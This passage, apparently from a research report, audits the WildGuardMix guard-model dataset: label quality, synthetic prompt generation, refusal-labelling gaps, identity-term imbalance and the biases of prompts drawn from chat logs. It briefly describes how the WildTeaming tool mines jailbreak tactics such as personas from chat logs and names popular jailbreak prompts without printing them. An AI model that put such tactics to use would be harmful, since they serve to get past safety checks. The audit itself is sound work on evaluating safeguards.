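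The test set consists entirely of synthetic prompts and responses, which people labelled. The human-written prompts are all in the training set, where models labelled them. The test can therefore show whether WildGuard agrees with people about synthetic prompts, but not whether the labels on the human-written prompts were right.

The test set is also smaller than its reported size of 5,299 items suggests. Rao and colleagues reach that total by adding 1,756 labels for prompt harm, 1,766 for response harm and 1,777 for refusal, but most exchanges carry all three. Elsewhere they say they started with 1,725 prompt-response pairs, which is fewer than the number of refusal labels, so at least one of these figures must be slightly wrong.

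### How well the labels match human judgement

To check GPT-4's labels, the researchers had people label 500 of the synthetic training items the same way as the test set. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote on 92% of the items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. Rao and colleagues conclude that the labels are high quality.

How good these figures are depends on how often people agree with each other. For the test set, the researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

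kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two annotators gave an item the same label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal.

A kappa of 0.55 corresponds to two annotators agreeing about 78% of the time. About 46% of the test prompts were harmful, so two annotators labelling at random in those proportions would agree 50% of the time, and 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.50 ≈ 0.78.

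An average pairwise agreement of 78% means that the three annotators split two to one on about a third of the prompts, since all three pairs agree when the vote is unanimous and only one pair agrees when it is split. On those prompts, either annotator in the majority could have reversed the label by voting the other way.

| | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (test set) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
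| Agreement between two annotators (estimated) | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Agreement of one annotator with the majority (estimated) | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 with the majority (500 training items) | 92% | 82% | 95% |

The estimates ignore "unsure" answers, and the last row comes from a different sample, so small differences between rows mean little. But the estimates suggest that GPT-4 was about as reliable as a single annotator on prompt harm and refusal, even though the annotator had an advantage because their own vote counts towards the majority.

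GPT-4 did clearly worse on response harm, scoring 82%, about 11 points below the estimate for one annotator. Errors in these labels could lead to over-refusal if the guard model learns from them to flag harmless answers. Rao and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4 labelled too many responses harmful or too few.

More important for studying bias, the audit left out the in-the-wild prompts, the annotator-written prompts and the complex-response items, and the paper gives only overall rates of agreement. If the sample had the same mix of topics as the synthetic data, about 42 of its 500 items concerned stereotypes or discrimination, which would be too few to show whether GPT-4 judged prompts about one group more strictly than prompts about another.

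The test labels are not fully independent of GPT-4 either. After the annotators voted, the researchers ran GPT-4 on the test set and rechecked the items where it disagreed with them. This is a sensible way to find human mistakes, but it misses those GPT-4 shared. If GPT-4 and the annotators were both too strict about some topic, nobody would have rechecked those labels.

### What the counts imply for refusals

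The 37,976 prompt-response pairs are all synthetic, since the in-the-wild and annotator-written items have no responses. The dataset therefore has no examples of how a model responds to a real user, and everything WildGuard learned from it about recognising a refusal comes from generated text. This is less of a problem than it would be for prompts, because the refusals a guard model classifies in use are also written by language models. But the training refusals come from a small set of models from 2024 or earlier, and most of those models were told to refuse.

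One strength of the pairs is that the guard model can't use the harmfulness of a prompt to guess whether the response refused it. Excluding the complex responses, 10,551 harmful prompts and 7,270 harmless ones each appear with one refusal and one compliant answer, so exactly half of the responses to each kind of prompt are refusals. One training example pairs the question "How do I cut through the noise to find the truth?" with a refusal to help bypass protected information. WildGuard learns to label this as a refusal of a harmless prompt.

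A chat model trained to imitate the same pairs would learn to refuse half of all harmless prompts. Tülu 3 avoided this by replacing the responses.

The refusal labels also depend on how the researchers defined refusal. They told annotators to count a full answer with a disclaimer as compliance, but to count a response as a refusal if it completes some of the user's tasks and declines others. They call this "selective refusal", a term that here does not refer to differences between groups.

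The share of harmful prompts also differs by origin. About 57% of the synthetic items are harmful, compared with 50% of the in-the-wild prompts and 22% of the annotator-written ones. A model that could recognise the style of paid annotators would therefore have a clue that a prompt was harmless. These counts don't show whether any model uses that clue.

The harmful share of annotator-written prompts is low because 6,000 of the 7,361 harmless ones come from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's dataset of conversations between paid workers and a chatbot. In that half, the workers were asking for help rather than testing the chatbot's limits. Without these 6,000 prompts, 61% of the annotator-written prompts would be harmful.

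Most of the harmful prompts (1,997 of 2,130) come from AegisSafetyTrain, which drew its prompts from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. The harmful and harmless prompts therefore come mainly from two different tasks and probably differ in topic as well as in harm. Ordinary requests for help are useful for teaching a guard model what most prompts look like, but they do little to prevent shortcuts because they seldom contain alarming words.

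### The largest named category of harm

Rao and colleagues sort the synthetic items into 13 named kinds of harm, a category for other harms, and a benign category. The counts below include a prompt twice if it appears with two responses. They add up to 75,360, which is 20 fewer than the synthetic total in the text.

| Category | Vanilla | Adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes and discrimination | 3,178 | 3,165 | 6,343 |
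| False or misleading information | 2,647 | 1,437 | 4,084 |
| Sensitive information about organisations | 1,801 | 1,264 | 3,065 |
| Toxic language and hate speech | 1,964 | 1,056 | 3,020 |
| Violence and physical harm | 2,121 | 780 | 2,901 |
| Private information about individuals | 1,008 | 1,527 | 2,535 |
| Encouraging unethical or unsafe actions | 1,658 | 762 | 2,420 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 1,164 | 1,116 | 2,280 |
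| Sexual content | 1,712 | 444 | 2,156 |
| Mental health and over-reliance | 1,231 | 582 | 1,813 |
| Copyright violations | 1,507 | 264 | 1,771 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,149 | 450 | 1,599 |
| Material harm from misinformation | 882 | 600 | 1,482 |
| Other harms | 553 | 7,100 | 7,653 |
| Benign | 11,849 | 20,389 | 32,238 |

Stereotypes and discrimination is the largest named category, with more than twice as many items as violence. It makes up about 15% of the harmful synthetic items and nearly a quarter of the harmful adversarial (disguised) items that have a named category. The total number of items about groups is probably higher, because hate speech is a separate category and more than a third of the harmful adversarial items are under "other harms".

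Whether this makes identity terms a shortcut depends on how often they also appear in harmless prompts. If every stereotype item names a group and no other harmful item does, about 15% of the benign items, or roughly 4,700, would also have to name one for group mentions to be uncorrelated with harm in the synthetic data.

WildGuardMix contains some harmless prompts that mention groups. One of the annotator-written examples in the paper asks for a discussion of equal pay for men and women. The synthetic part includes contrastive benign prompts modelled on ten types from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. But only one type, absurd discrimination against a real group, has to name a real group. A related type applies real discrimination to an absurd target, as in a question about why castles can't marry. Such prompts may help a model treat the language of discrimination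 as harmless in some contexts, but they don't balance harmful mentions of real groups with harmless ones.

Nobody appears to have published a count of identity terms by label for WildGuardMix, so it is not known whether the benign items come close to the 4,700 needed. Even if they did, individual terms could be unbalanced. For example, "Muslim" might appear mostly in harmful prompts and "Canadian" mostly in harmless ones, and a total for all groups would not show either imbalance.

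The count would not be hard to make. Islam and Surdeanu used a suitable measure when training their own guard model, which they call a polarization score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

score = |safe uses − unsafe uses| ÷ (safe uses + unsafe uses)

A word that appears equally often in safe and unsafe contexts scores 0, and one that appears in only one of them scores close to 1. The word "exploit" in the earlier invented dataset, with 90 harmful uses and 5 harmless ones, would score 0.89. Islam and Surdeanu used the scores to penalize some of their model's mistakes more heavily, not to audit the data. For about two-thirds of the WildGuardMix examples, they also had GPT-4o-mini mark the words that justified the label. Counting how often it marked a group's name as unsafe would be an even more direct test.

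For comparison, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, includes a test set that inserts 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe templates. Each term appears equally often under both labels, so a model can't do well on the test by reacting to the terms alone. The same method could produce balanced training data.

The WildGuardMix test set is a poor tool for finding an imbalance after training. It has only 76 prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, and none has a label for the group it targets. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore used ChatGPT to sort them into nine broad topics, such as religion and disability, with an average of about eight prompts each. If a guard model missed half the prompts on one of these topics, its recall on the whole test would fall by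 only about half a percentage point.

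## Prompts and responses generated by language models

Language models wrote about 87% of the training items in WildGuardMix, so the instructions given to those models shape much of what a guard model learns from the dataset. Rao and colleagues publish the instructions, which show where a skew could enter at each step, but for most steps nobody has measured whether one did.

### From a list of harms to harmful prompts

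The researchers began with 13 kinds of harm under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They then manually listed narrow topics within each kind, such as body shaming and discrimination over immigration status.

A harm that nobody listed can enter the data only by accident. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps by comparing WildGuardMix with their own Nvidia dataset, Aegis 2.0, using a program that groups texts by subject. They report that WildGuardMix has little on suicide and self-harm or on the sexual abuse of children, neither of which has its own category among WildGuardMix's 13. They also say that Aegis 2.0 covers racism, sexism and immigration well and WildGuardMix doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with stereotypes and discrimination being the largest named category in WildGuardMix. The paper gives no counts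 for these subjects, so the comparison is rough, and it comes from the developers of a competing dataset.

For each narrow topic, Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three diverse requests that "should be refused by a language model". The instruction described the kind of harm but left GPT-4 to determine which requests should be refused. Some narrow topics may not contain three clearly harmful requests, so GPT-4 could have included mild ones that were then labeled harmful. The human audit limits how common this can be, since people agreed with 92% of the sampled labels for prompt harm, but it doesn't show whether the other 8% were mostly too strict.

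One instruction template lies behind all these prompts, which could make their phrasing uniform. To remove near-duplicates, the researchers compared the three-word sequences in each pair of prompts, with a cut-off of 0.5 for the overlap. The usual measure of overlap is:

overlap = sequences found in both prompts ÷ sequences found in either prompt

One of the printed examples is a request for a response implying that all Japanese people are workaholics. It has ten words and so eight three-word sequences. Replacing "Japanese" with "Korean" changes three of them, so the two versions share 5 of 11 distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.45, and both would be kept. In a 12-word prompt with the group's name in the middle, the same swap gives an overlap of 7 in 13, or 0.54, and one version would be removed.

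The filter therefore tends to delete longer prompts that differ only in the group they name, though such prompts are needed to teach a model that the group doesn't matter. It is much less effective at removing prompts that repeat a sentence pattern. Two ten-word prompts that both open with "Write a response that implies" but otherwise differ completely have an overlap of 3 in 13. These are calculations from the stated rule, and the paper doesn't report how uniform the remaining prompts are.

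*Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) measured uniformity in a related kind of text. The researchers altered models so that they would not refuse, then had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. Human-written toxic versions of the same sentences contained 390 distinct insults, and the generated versions contained between 293 and 367, depending on the model. Qwen3 32B used one expletive 15,413 times, while the most common insult in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

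The repetition varied by model, however. Llama 3 8B's most common insult made up 41% of all uses of its top five insults, compared with 42% for the human writers and 56% for Qwen3 32B.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

GPT-4 also wrote the contrastive benign prompts. The researchers asked it for requests that a model should not reject even though they might seem harmful, and gave the example of how to smash a ball in tennis. They requested one type at a time, using the ten types from XSTest:

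- homonyms
- figurative language
- safe targets
- safe contexts
- definitions
- real discrimination against a nonsense group
- nonsense discrimination against a real group
- historical events
- private information about public bodies
- private information about fictional characters

One of the resulting prompts asks for Captain Ahab's social security number. GPT-4 wrote a second set of harmless prompts on sensitive but safe topics.

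Contrastive prompts can reduce over-refusal, but only for the words and subjects they cover, and this pipeline did not match them to the harmful topics. The harmful prompts are based on a list of harms, while most of the contrastive ones are based on a list of ways to misread a question. Because the list of harms includes discrimination over immigration status, some harmful prompts will be about immigrants, but no step ensures that any harmless ones are, such as a question about how to renew a visa. A group could easily appear more often in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, but confirming this would require a count of identity terms by label.

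The form of the sentence might be another clue to whether a prompt is labeled harmful. All eight harmless prompts that the paper prints as representative are questions, while the one direct harmful prompt is a command. Nine examples are weak evidence, but anyone with the dataset could check the pattern in an afternoon.

The direct prompts from this pipeline are also unevenly split. The paper's breakdown lists 16,513 harmful and 6,017 harmless ones, so 73% are harmful. A tool called WildTeaming rewrote prompts of both kinds as disguised versions, in nearly equal numbers. It is unknown whether the imbalance among direct prompts makes WildGuard more likely to label direct requests in GPT-4's style as harmful, and the thousands of harmless annotator-written prompts may offset it.

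WildGuard has an F1 of 0.947 for detecting harmful responses on a test made from XSTest prompts, the highest of the tools compared. But WildGuard's harmless prompts were built from XSTest types, and Ghosh and colleagues mark the test as "in-domain" for WildGuard because the training data resembles it. The high score is therefore weaker evidence about harmless prompts of other types.

### Responses made to order

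The researchers sent each synthetic prompt to eight models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and three versions of Dolphin. They added a sentence telling the model either that the request was harmless and it should comply, or that the request was potentially harmful and it should refuse. They included the instruction to comply because the models often refused even benign prompts without it.

A model told to refuse a harmless prompt has to invent a reason, so its refusals may not resemble genuine over-refusals, in which a model has misread something specific in the prompt. If so, a guard model trained on the invented refusals would be worse at recognising genuine ones, but Rao and colleagues did not compare the two.

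The choice of models could also bias the data. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmful requests even when told to comply, so the harmful answers that survived filtering may come disproportionately from less cautious models. A guard model could then learn to recognise those models' style as well as the harm. This too is only plausible, because the paper does not say which model wrote which responses.

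In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues measured one consequence of making responses this way by auditing WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They counted the responses to harmful prompts by whether each was a refusal and whether it was labeled harmful.

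| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix have the label "unharmful", as do all but 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train. This is because developers usually make such data by instructing a model either to refuse or to comply. A model told to refuse normally declines and stops, so its response contains nothing harmful, while a model told to comply supplies the harmful content without declining. A response that declines and still contains something harmful therefore appears only when a model fails to follow its instruction.

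Most of these labels are probably correct, because most refusals are harmless. But WildGuardMix has no refusals of harmful prompts that are labeled harmful, so a guard model can classify all of these refusals correctly from the refusal wording alone. Training therefore does little to teach it to check the rest of the response.

A count of zero is still surprising, because at GR-Train's rate of 0.58%, WildGuardMix would have about 61 refusals labelled harmful. The definition of a refusal allows for them, since it includes responses that complete some of the user's tasks and decline others. GPT-4 may have labelled every refusal harmless, or the filtering may have removed the exceptions.

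The complex responses, which GPT-4 wrote to cover difficult cases, did not fill the gap, because none of the 12 templates used to prompt it included an instruction to write a harmful refusal. Few of the complex responses seem to be to harmful prompts at all. Rao and colleagues report 10,551 harmful prompts with two responses each, or 21,102 responses. If the audited version of the dataset matches those counts, only the remaining 184 responses to harmful prompts are complex responses.

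Feng and colleagues found that guard models trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train rely more on refusal wording than those trained on Aegis 2.0 data. This finding fits the audit, but it comes from comparing finished models. The three guard models in the first group differ from the two in the second in size, prompts and label sources, as well as in the refusals they learned from. Isolating the effect of the refusals would require retraining one guard model with and without the missing combination while keeping everything else the same.

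A guard model that relies on refusal wording misses harm, which is the opposite of over-refusal. But about 78% of the table's compliant responses to harmful prompts are labelled harmful, so a guard model might also learn the opposite error and flag any helpful answer to a sensitive question as harmful. The 2,294 harmless compliant responses make this less likely, but the audit did not test whether it happens.

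### The varied safe responses in Aegis 2.0

For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues took prompts from existing collections and generated responses with Mistral 7B, an early open model. It complied with many harmful requests, so the dataset had too few refusals. They therefore had another model, Gemma 2 27B, write 5,200 safe responses. Some simply decline, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences, teach something relevant or steer the conversation towards a safer subject. All 5,200 received the label "safe" automatically.

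The researchers retrained their guard model with and without these responses, so this tests the data better than comparing finished models would. They repeated the test with three ways of describing the harm categories to the model and averaged three runs of each. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harm, with averages across two prompt tests and two response tests, including XSTest.

| How the instructions described harm | Average, without → with | XSTest responses, without → with |
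|---|---|---|
| Main categories with descriptions | 0.793 → 0.812 | 0.832 → 0.860 |
| Names of main categories | 0.787 → 0.813 | 0.789 → 0.886 |
| Names of all categories | 0.803 → 0.808 | 0.847 → 0.883 |

The average rose in every version, but by only half a point in the one the researchers preferred. (According to the paper's text, the version with descriptions gained most, but its figures show a larger gain for the names of the main categories.) Most of the improvement came from XSTest. On Aegis 2.0's own test set, F1 for responses fell from 0.876 to 0.866 with the preferred version.

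These results can't show that variety caused the improvement, because the researchers did not try adding 5,200 plain refusals instead. They also don't measure how much the model relies on refusal wording. Varied safe responses teach a guard model that a response can be safe without such wording, but not that a response with it can be harmful. Mistral 7B may have produced some harmful responses with refusal wording, since nobody told it which way to answer, but Feng and colleagues give no count for Aegis 2.0.

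Aegis 2.0 is also less independent of WildGuardMix than it looks. Its annotators labelled whole conversations, so the researchers used three language models to decide whether the response in an unsafe conversation was harmful. They chose those models and their instructions by how well the resulting labels agreed with WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. WildGuard was trained mainly on GPT-4's labels, so some of GPT-4's criteria for harm probably passed into Aegis 2.0, even though its developers avoided using GPT-4.

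### Comparisons with human-written data

Researchers disagree about how well generated text can replace human text in training. *ToxiLab* (2024), which tested six open models as generators of toxic training data, called earlier results mixed, as did *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), a study of cyberbullying. Most controlled comparisons of generated and human text come from work on hate speech and toxic language. They are useful evidence about generated data, but they don't measure refusals.

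Pletenev and colleagues trained a model to rewrite toxic sentences politely, using toxic sentences that were either human-written or generated by language models. They scored the rewrites on politeness, preserved meaning and fluency, and combined the three scores into one. The model scored 0.481 when trained on human-written toxic sentences, and 0.428 to 0.459, or 5% to 11% lower, when trained on generated toxic versions of the same neutral sentences.

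The loss reached 33% when the generated examples started from negative film reviews instead. But the test sentences came from the original human dataset, so this larger loss reflects both the use of generated text and the change of subject.

The researchers attribute the weaker results from generated data to its narrower range of insults, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. The largest Llama 3 model used the fewest distinct insults, 293, yet its data produced a better rewriting model than the data from Llama 3 8B, which used 342. One dataset built from film reviews had 386, almost as many as the human data, but its rewriting model scored only 0.338. How often a generator repeats its most common insults may matter more than how many different ones it uses, or the generated sentences may differ from human ones in some other way.

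Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, got a more favourable result when they had a model rewrite existing posts and trained abusive-language classifiers on the rewritten versions. According to the abstract published by FBK, an Italian research institute, these classifiers performed about as well as one trained on the originals, and sometimes better. Training on the rewritten posts also seemed to improve performance on posts from a different dataset.

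The two results are compatible if a model distorts training data more when it invents harmful content than when it rephrases what a person wrote. An earlier experiment by the Pletenev group fits this explanation. When people wrote the toxic half of each pair and a model wrote only the neutral half, the trained model did about as well as with fully human data. In WildGuardMix, models wrote both the harmful prompts and the harmful answers, so by this reasoning it is more exposed to distortion, although no one in these studies tested a guard model.

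Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, examined whether generated text can help groups that a dataset covers poorly. They began with 1,000 human-written posts and aimed to add 30,000 synthetic ones. In some versions, they told the generator which of seven kinds of identity to write about and divided the posts equally among them. They requested both hateful and non-hateful posts about each, so that mentioning a group would not itself become a sign of hate. The WildGuardMix pipeline has no equivalent step.

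They compared the generated posts with two simple alternatives. One repeated the original posts until there were 31,000. The other made new posts by replacing, inserting, moving and deleting words at random. The table shows F1 for hateful posts, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | All posts | Religion | National origin | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human posts | 0.652 | 0.485 | 0.497 | 0.545 |
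| Same posts, repeated | 0.653 | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.555 |
| With word edits | 0.714 | 0.601 | 0.582 | 0.589 |
| With Llama 3.1 8B posts, group not specified | 0.690 | 0.533 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
| With Llama 3.1 8B posts, group specified | 0.701 | 0.589 | 0.578 | 0.620 |

The Llama rows are for the base model, which saw three example posts before writing each new one. Its posts improved detection for all three of these poorly served groups, but word edits did at least as well for every group except age. For religion, repeating the original posts produced about three-quarters of the gain from word edits, so much of that gain required no new text. Specifying the group helped this version of Llama but slightly hurt the instruction-tuned version, whose overall score was 0.695 with the group and 0.709 without. Scores varied considerably between runs, especially for religion.

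The filtering may have limited what the generated posts could add. Casula and Tonelli trained a classifier on the 1,000 human posts and discarded any generated post that the classifier labeled differently than intended. This removes mistakes, but it also removes correct examples that the classifier mislabels because they differ from its training data, such as hate aimed at a group that rarely appears there. In one setting, only about 300 hateful posts remained. WildGuardMix has a similar weakness because GPT-4 checked responses against the intended labels, so an unusual example kept its label only if GPT-4 classified it the same way.

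The closest evidence on guard models themselves comes from comparing WildGuard with a model trained on Aegis 2.0, which uses existing prompts instead of newly generated ones. Each model did better on its own dataset's test. WildGuard's F1 for prompt harm was 0.889 on the WildGuardMix test and 0.819 on the Aegis 2.0 test, while the Aegis model scored 0.821 and 0.868 on the same tests. The origin of the prompts may explain part of this pattern, but the datasets also define harm differently.

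### When generated data is the better choice

Generated data is most useful when real examples of a harm are rare. Only 9,046 of the 35,243 posts in the corpus that Casula and Tonelli used are hateful, and few of the posts concern age or disability, so collecting more of them would be slow. *ToxiGAN* (2026) used a language model to guide a smaller generator of toxic text. It tested this approach on four datasets and concluded that the generated examples can be as effective as real annotated data when real data is scarce.

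A company may also need a guard model for a rule that no public dataset covers. *BARRED* (2026) generates training data from a description of the task and a few unlabelled examples, and has models debate whether each generated example is labelled correctly. On four tasks, including regulatory compliance, guard models with 3 billion parameters trained on this data matched or beat much larger general-purpose models. This is good evidence that generated data can be enough for a narrow rule. Whether it is better than human-written data remains untested here, because the guard models were compared with other models and not with the same model trained on human examples.

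Developers can also choose the balance of generated data in advance, as Rao and colleagues did when they gave each prompt both a refusal and a compliant answer. A developer worried about identity terms could request equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts for every group. But equal numbers would not make the content equally varied. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, warns that synthetic abuse data can carry over or amplify the biases of the model that wrote it. If the generator's harmless prompts about Muslims were all about Ramadan, a guard model trained on the data could still flag a question about mosque funding, even though the dataset contained as many harmless prompts about Muslims as harmful ones.

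Generated prompts also spare people some unpleasant work and some loss of privacy. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 had to volunteer to see potentially toxic content and sign an acknowledgement before they began. Real posts and conversations can reveal who wrote them, and legal or platform restrictions can prevent researchers from sharing them. Having a language model rewrite real posts is a compromise. Casula and colleagues inspected their rewritten posts by hand and found that the originals could no longer be traced online.

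## Prompts taken from real conversations

Prompts from real conversations lack the patterns that a generator introduces, but they have other biases. All 1,888 in-the-wild prompts in WildGuardMix, 2.2% of its training items, come from two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Researchers collected both by offering free chatbots and keeping the transcripts, so the logs cover only people who sought out a free chatbot and accepted that strangers might read their chats.

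### Who used the free chatbots

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where anyone could try 25 language models without paying or registering. About half were with one version of Vicuna, an open chatbot that was the site's default. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains slightly more than a million conversations, collected by giving people free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

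| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Models | 25, mostly open ones | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Distinct IP addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| English share of turns | 78% | 53% |
| Next most common languages | Portuguese, Russian | Chinese, Russian |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API | 3.1% (small sample) | 6.1% |

Neither group of users resembles the general public. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, a 2026 analysis of the English conversations, treats those conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. WildChat's users probably came largely from the IT community and from Reddit forums where people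 had posted the link.

A few sources can also produce a great deal of text in a log. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations in a later, larger release of WildChat. The researchers removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 IP addresses.

LMSYS users agreed to share their conversations by accepting the site's terms of use, while WildChat users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that their data could be published. People with a sensitive medical or legal question probably left at that point more often than people who wanted help with code. But neither service required an account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this anonymity attracted toxic use.

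Both teams kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them, but they tried to remove personal information. Zheng and colleagues dropped whole conversations that contained any. This protected people but presumably also removed some requests to expose a private person's details, and a guard model needs to recognise such requests.

### ToxicChat and its human labels

ToxicChat is a much smaller collection, but people labelled a large part of it. To build it, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled first messages sent to the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023, then removed uninformative text, personal information and the few messages that were not in English. Of the 10,166 prompts in the final set, 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content.

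Four of the researchers labelled the prompts themselves. They all started with the same 720 prompts and agreed on 96.11% of them. This percentage overstates their consistency, because annotators who label nearly everything harmless will usually agree by chance. If the figure is the average agreement between two annotators, chance would give about 87%, and kappa would be about 0.71. This is still higher than the kappa of 0.55 for prompt harm on the WildGuardMix test set.

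To save work, the team then used Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. They accepted the 4,668 of 7,599 first-round prompts that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading them. Two people reviewed each remaining prompt, and the team discussed every disagreement. They also had GPT-4 look for toxic prompts they had missed.

The low threshold makes this shortcut defensible. In the trial, it would have missed only one of 48 toxic prompts. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, but that is still far lower than at the recommended threshold of 0.7, where Perspective found 2.7% of the toxic prompts.

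### Searching for harm with a classifier

WildGuardMix's in-the-wild portion contains 944 harmful prompts. At ToxicChat's rate, a developer would have to read about 13,300 random prompts to find that many. Running an existing classifier over the log and keeping what it flags takes much less work, but it finds only the kinds of harmful prompts that the classifier can already detect.

OpenAI's Moderation API recognised 11.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, for an F1 of 20.6%, and 10.5% of the jailbreaks. Rao and colleagues measured an F1 of 25.4% on ToxicChat, perhaps because they used a different version of the API or a different part of the test. They measured an F1 of 12.1% on their own test prompts.

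WildChat also shows that a single classifier can miss many toxic messages. Zhao and colleagues ran both OpenAI's service and Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, on every user message. OpenAI's service flagged 6.05% and Detoxify 8.12%, but both flagged only 3.73%. OpenAI's service therefore missed more than half of what Detoxify flagged. When the researchers checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic.

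Searching real conversations for harmful prompts turns up mostly sexual content. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the WildChat user messages that OpenAI's service flagged. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the service flagged 54,427 conversations, including 33,968 for sexual content and only 3,591 for hate. If the 944 harmful prompts in WildGuardMix follow these proportions, only about 20 to 60 contain hate speech. Real users would then have contributed very little to what WildGuard learned about hate speech.

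The same service affects a far larger part of WildGuardMix through the adversarial prompts. WildTeaming, the tool that disguises direct requests, uses the Moderation API to find potentially harmful messages in the two logs. GPT-4 then separates what each user wanted from the tactics they used to get it, such as assigning the chatbot a persona. WildTeaming picks two to seven of these tactics at random and applies them to a new request. The counts in the paper imply that it produced about 40,000 adversarial items, or 47% of the training set. If a tactic appeared only in messages the API missed, WildTeaming could not use it.

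The tactics it did find probably lean towards erotic role-play. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most common jailbreak prompts in WildChat, most of which users had copied from the internet. Three of them, Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan, made up about two-thirds of the uses. Just 211 users sent Narotica a total of 3,903 times. This repetition narrows the range of tactics that WildGuard learns from, though the balance of harmful and harmless adversarial prompts should keep it from treating a persona as a sign of harm.

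### When the classifier's verdict becomes the label

Rao and colleagues used the API's output as the label for the in-the-wild prompts, so its mistakes went into the training data as correct answers. A developer could instead use a classifier to find prompts and then ask people to check the results.

A rough calculation shows how many of the "benign" prompts might be harmful. Suppose 10,000 logged prompts contain 710 toxic ones, as in ToxicChat, and the API performs as it did there. It would flag 83 of the toxic prompts and about 15 harmless ones. The other 627 toxic prompts would make up 6.3% of those it passes as harmless. If the developers chose their 944 "benign" prompts at random from the ones that passed, about 60 would be toxic by ToxicChat's standard. Some others would break WildGuardMix's broader rules on subjects such as misinformation.

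The API's poor recall doesn't ruin the benign half, because most logged prompts are harmless. The "harmful" half might contain more errors. About 16% of the API's flags on ToxicChat were wrong, and the same rate would put roughly 150 harmless prompts among the 944.

However, the missed prompts are a biased sample of harmful prompts. They are likely to be indirect, disguised or about subjects that the API doesn't cover. A guard model trained on them would learn to allow similar requests.

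Over-refusal is more likely to come from a gap in the benign half, which contains only prompts that the API classified as harmless. If the API wrongly flags prompts containing some word, harmless prompts with that word end up in the harmful half, and the benign half has no counterexamples. Contrastive benign prompts would fill the gap, but this kind of search removes them.

### Errors that differ between groups

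The service may also affect which prompts get the wrong label. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on sentences that combined a group, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to exclude or harm the group, according to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication. The systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class and personal interests, and they differed widely on statements about Christians.

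In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries using texts from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain more implicit hate. The table gives results for the two services used in building WildGuardMix and ToxicChat.

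| Dataset | OpenAI: harmless flagged | OpenAI: hateful missed | Perspective: harmless flagged | Perspective: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 5.6% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| SBIC | 9.0% | 53.4% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Civil Comments | 17.1% | 25.6% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | 41.1% | 8.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

(The 33.2% for OpenAI doesn't fit the accuracy of 70.3% that the paper reports for the same test. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that accuracy implies about 54% missed.)

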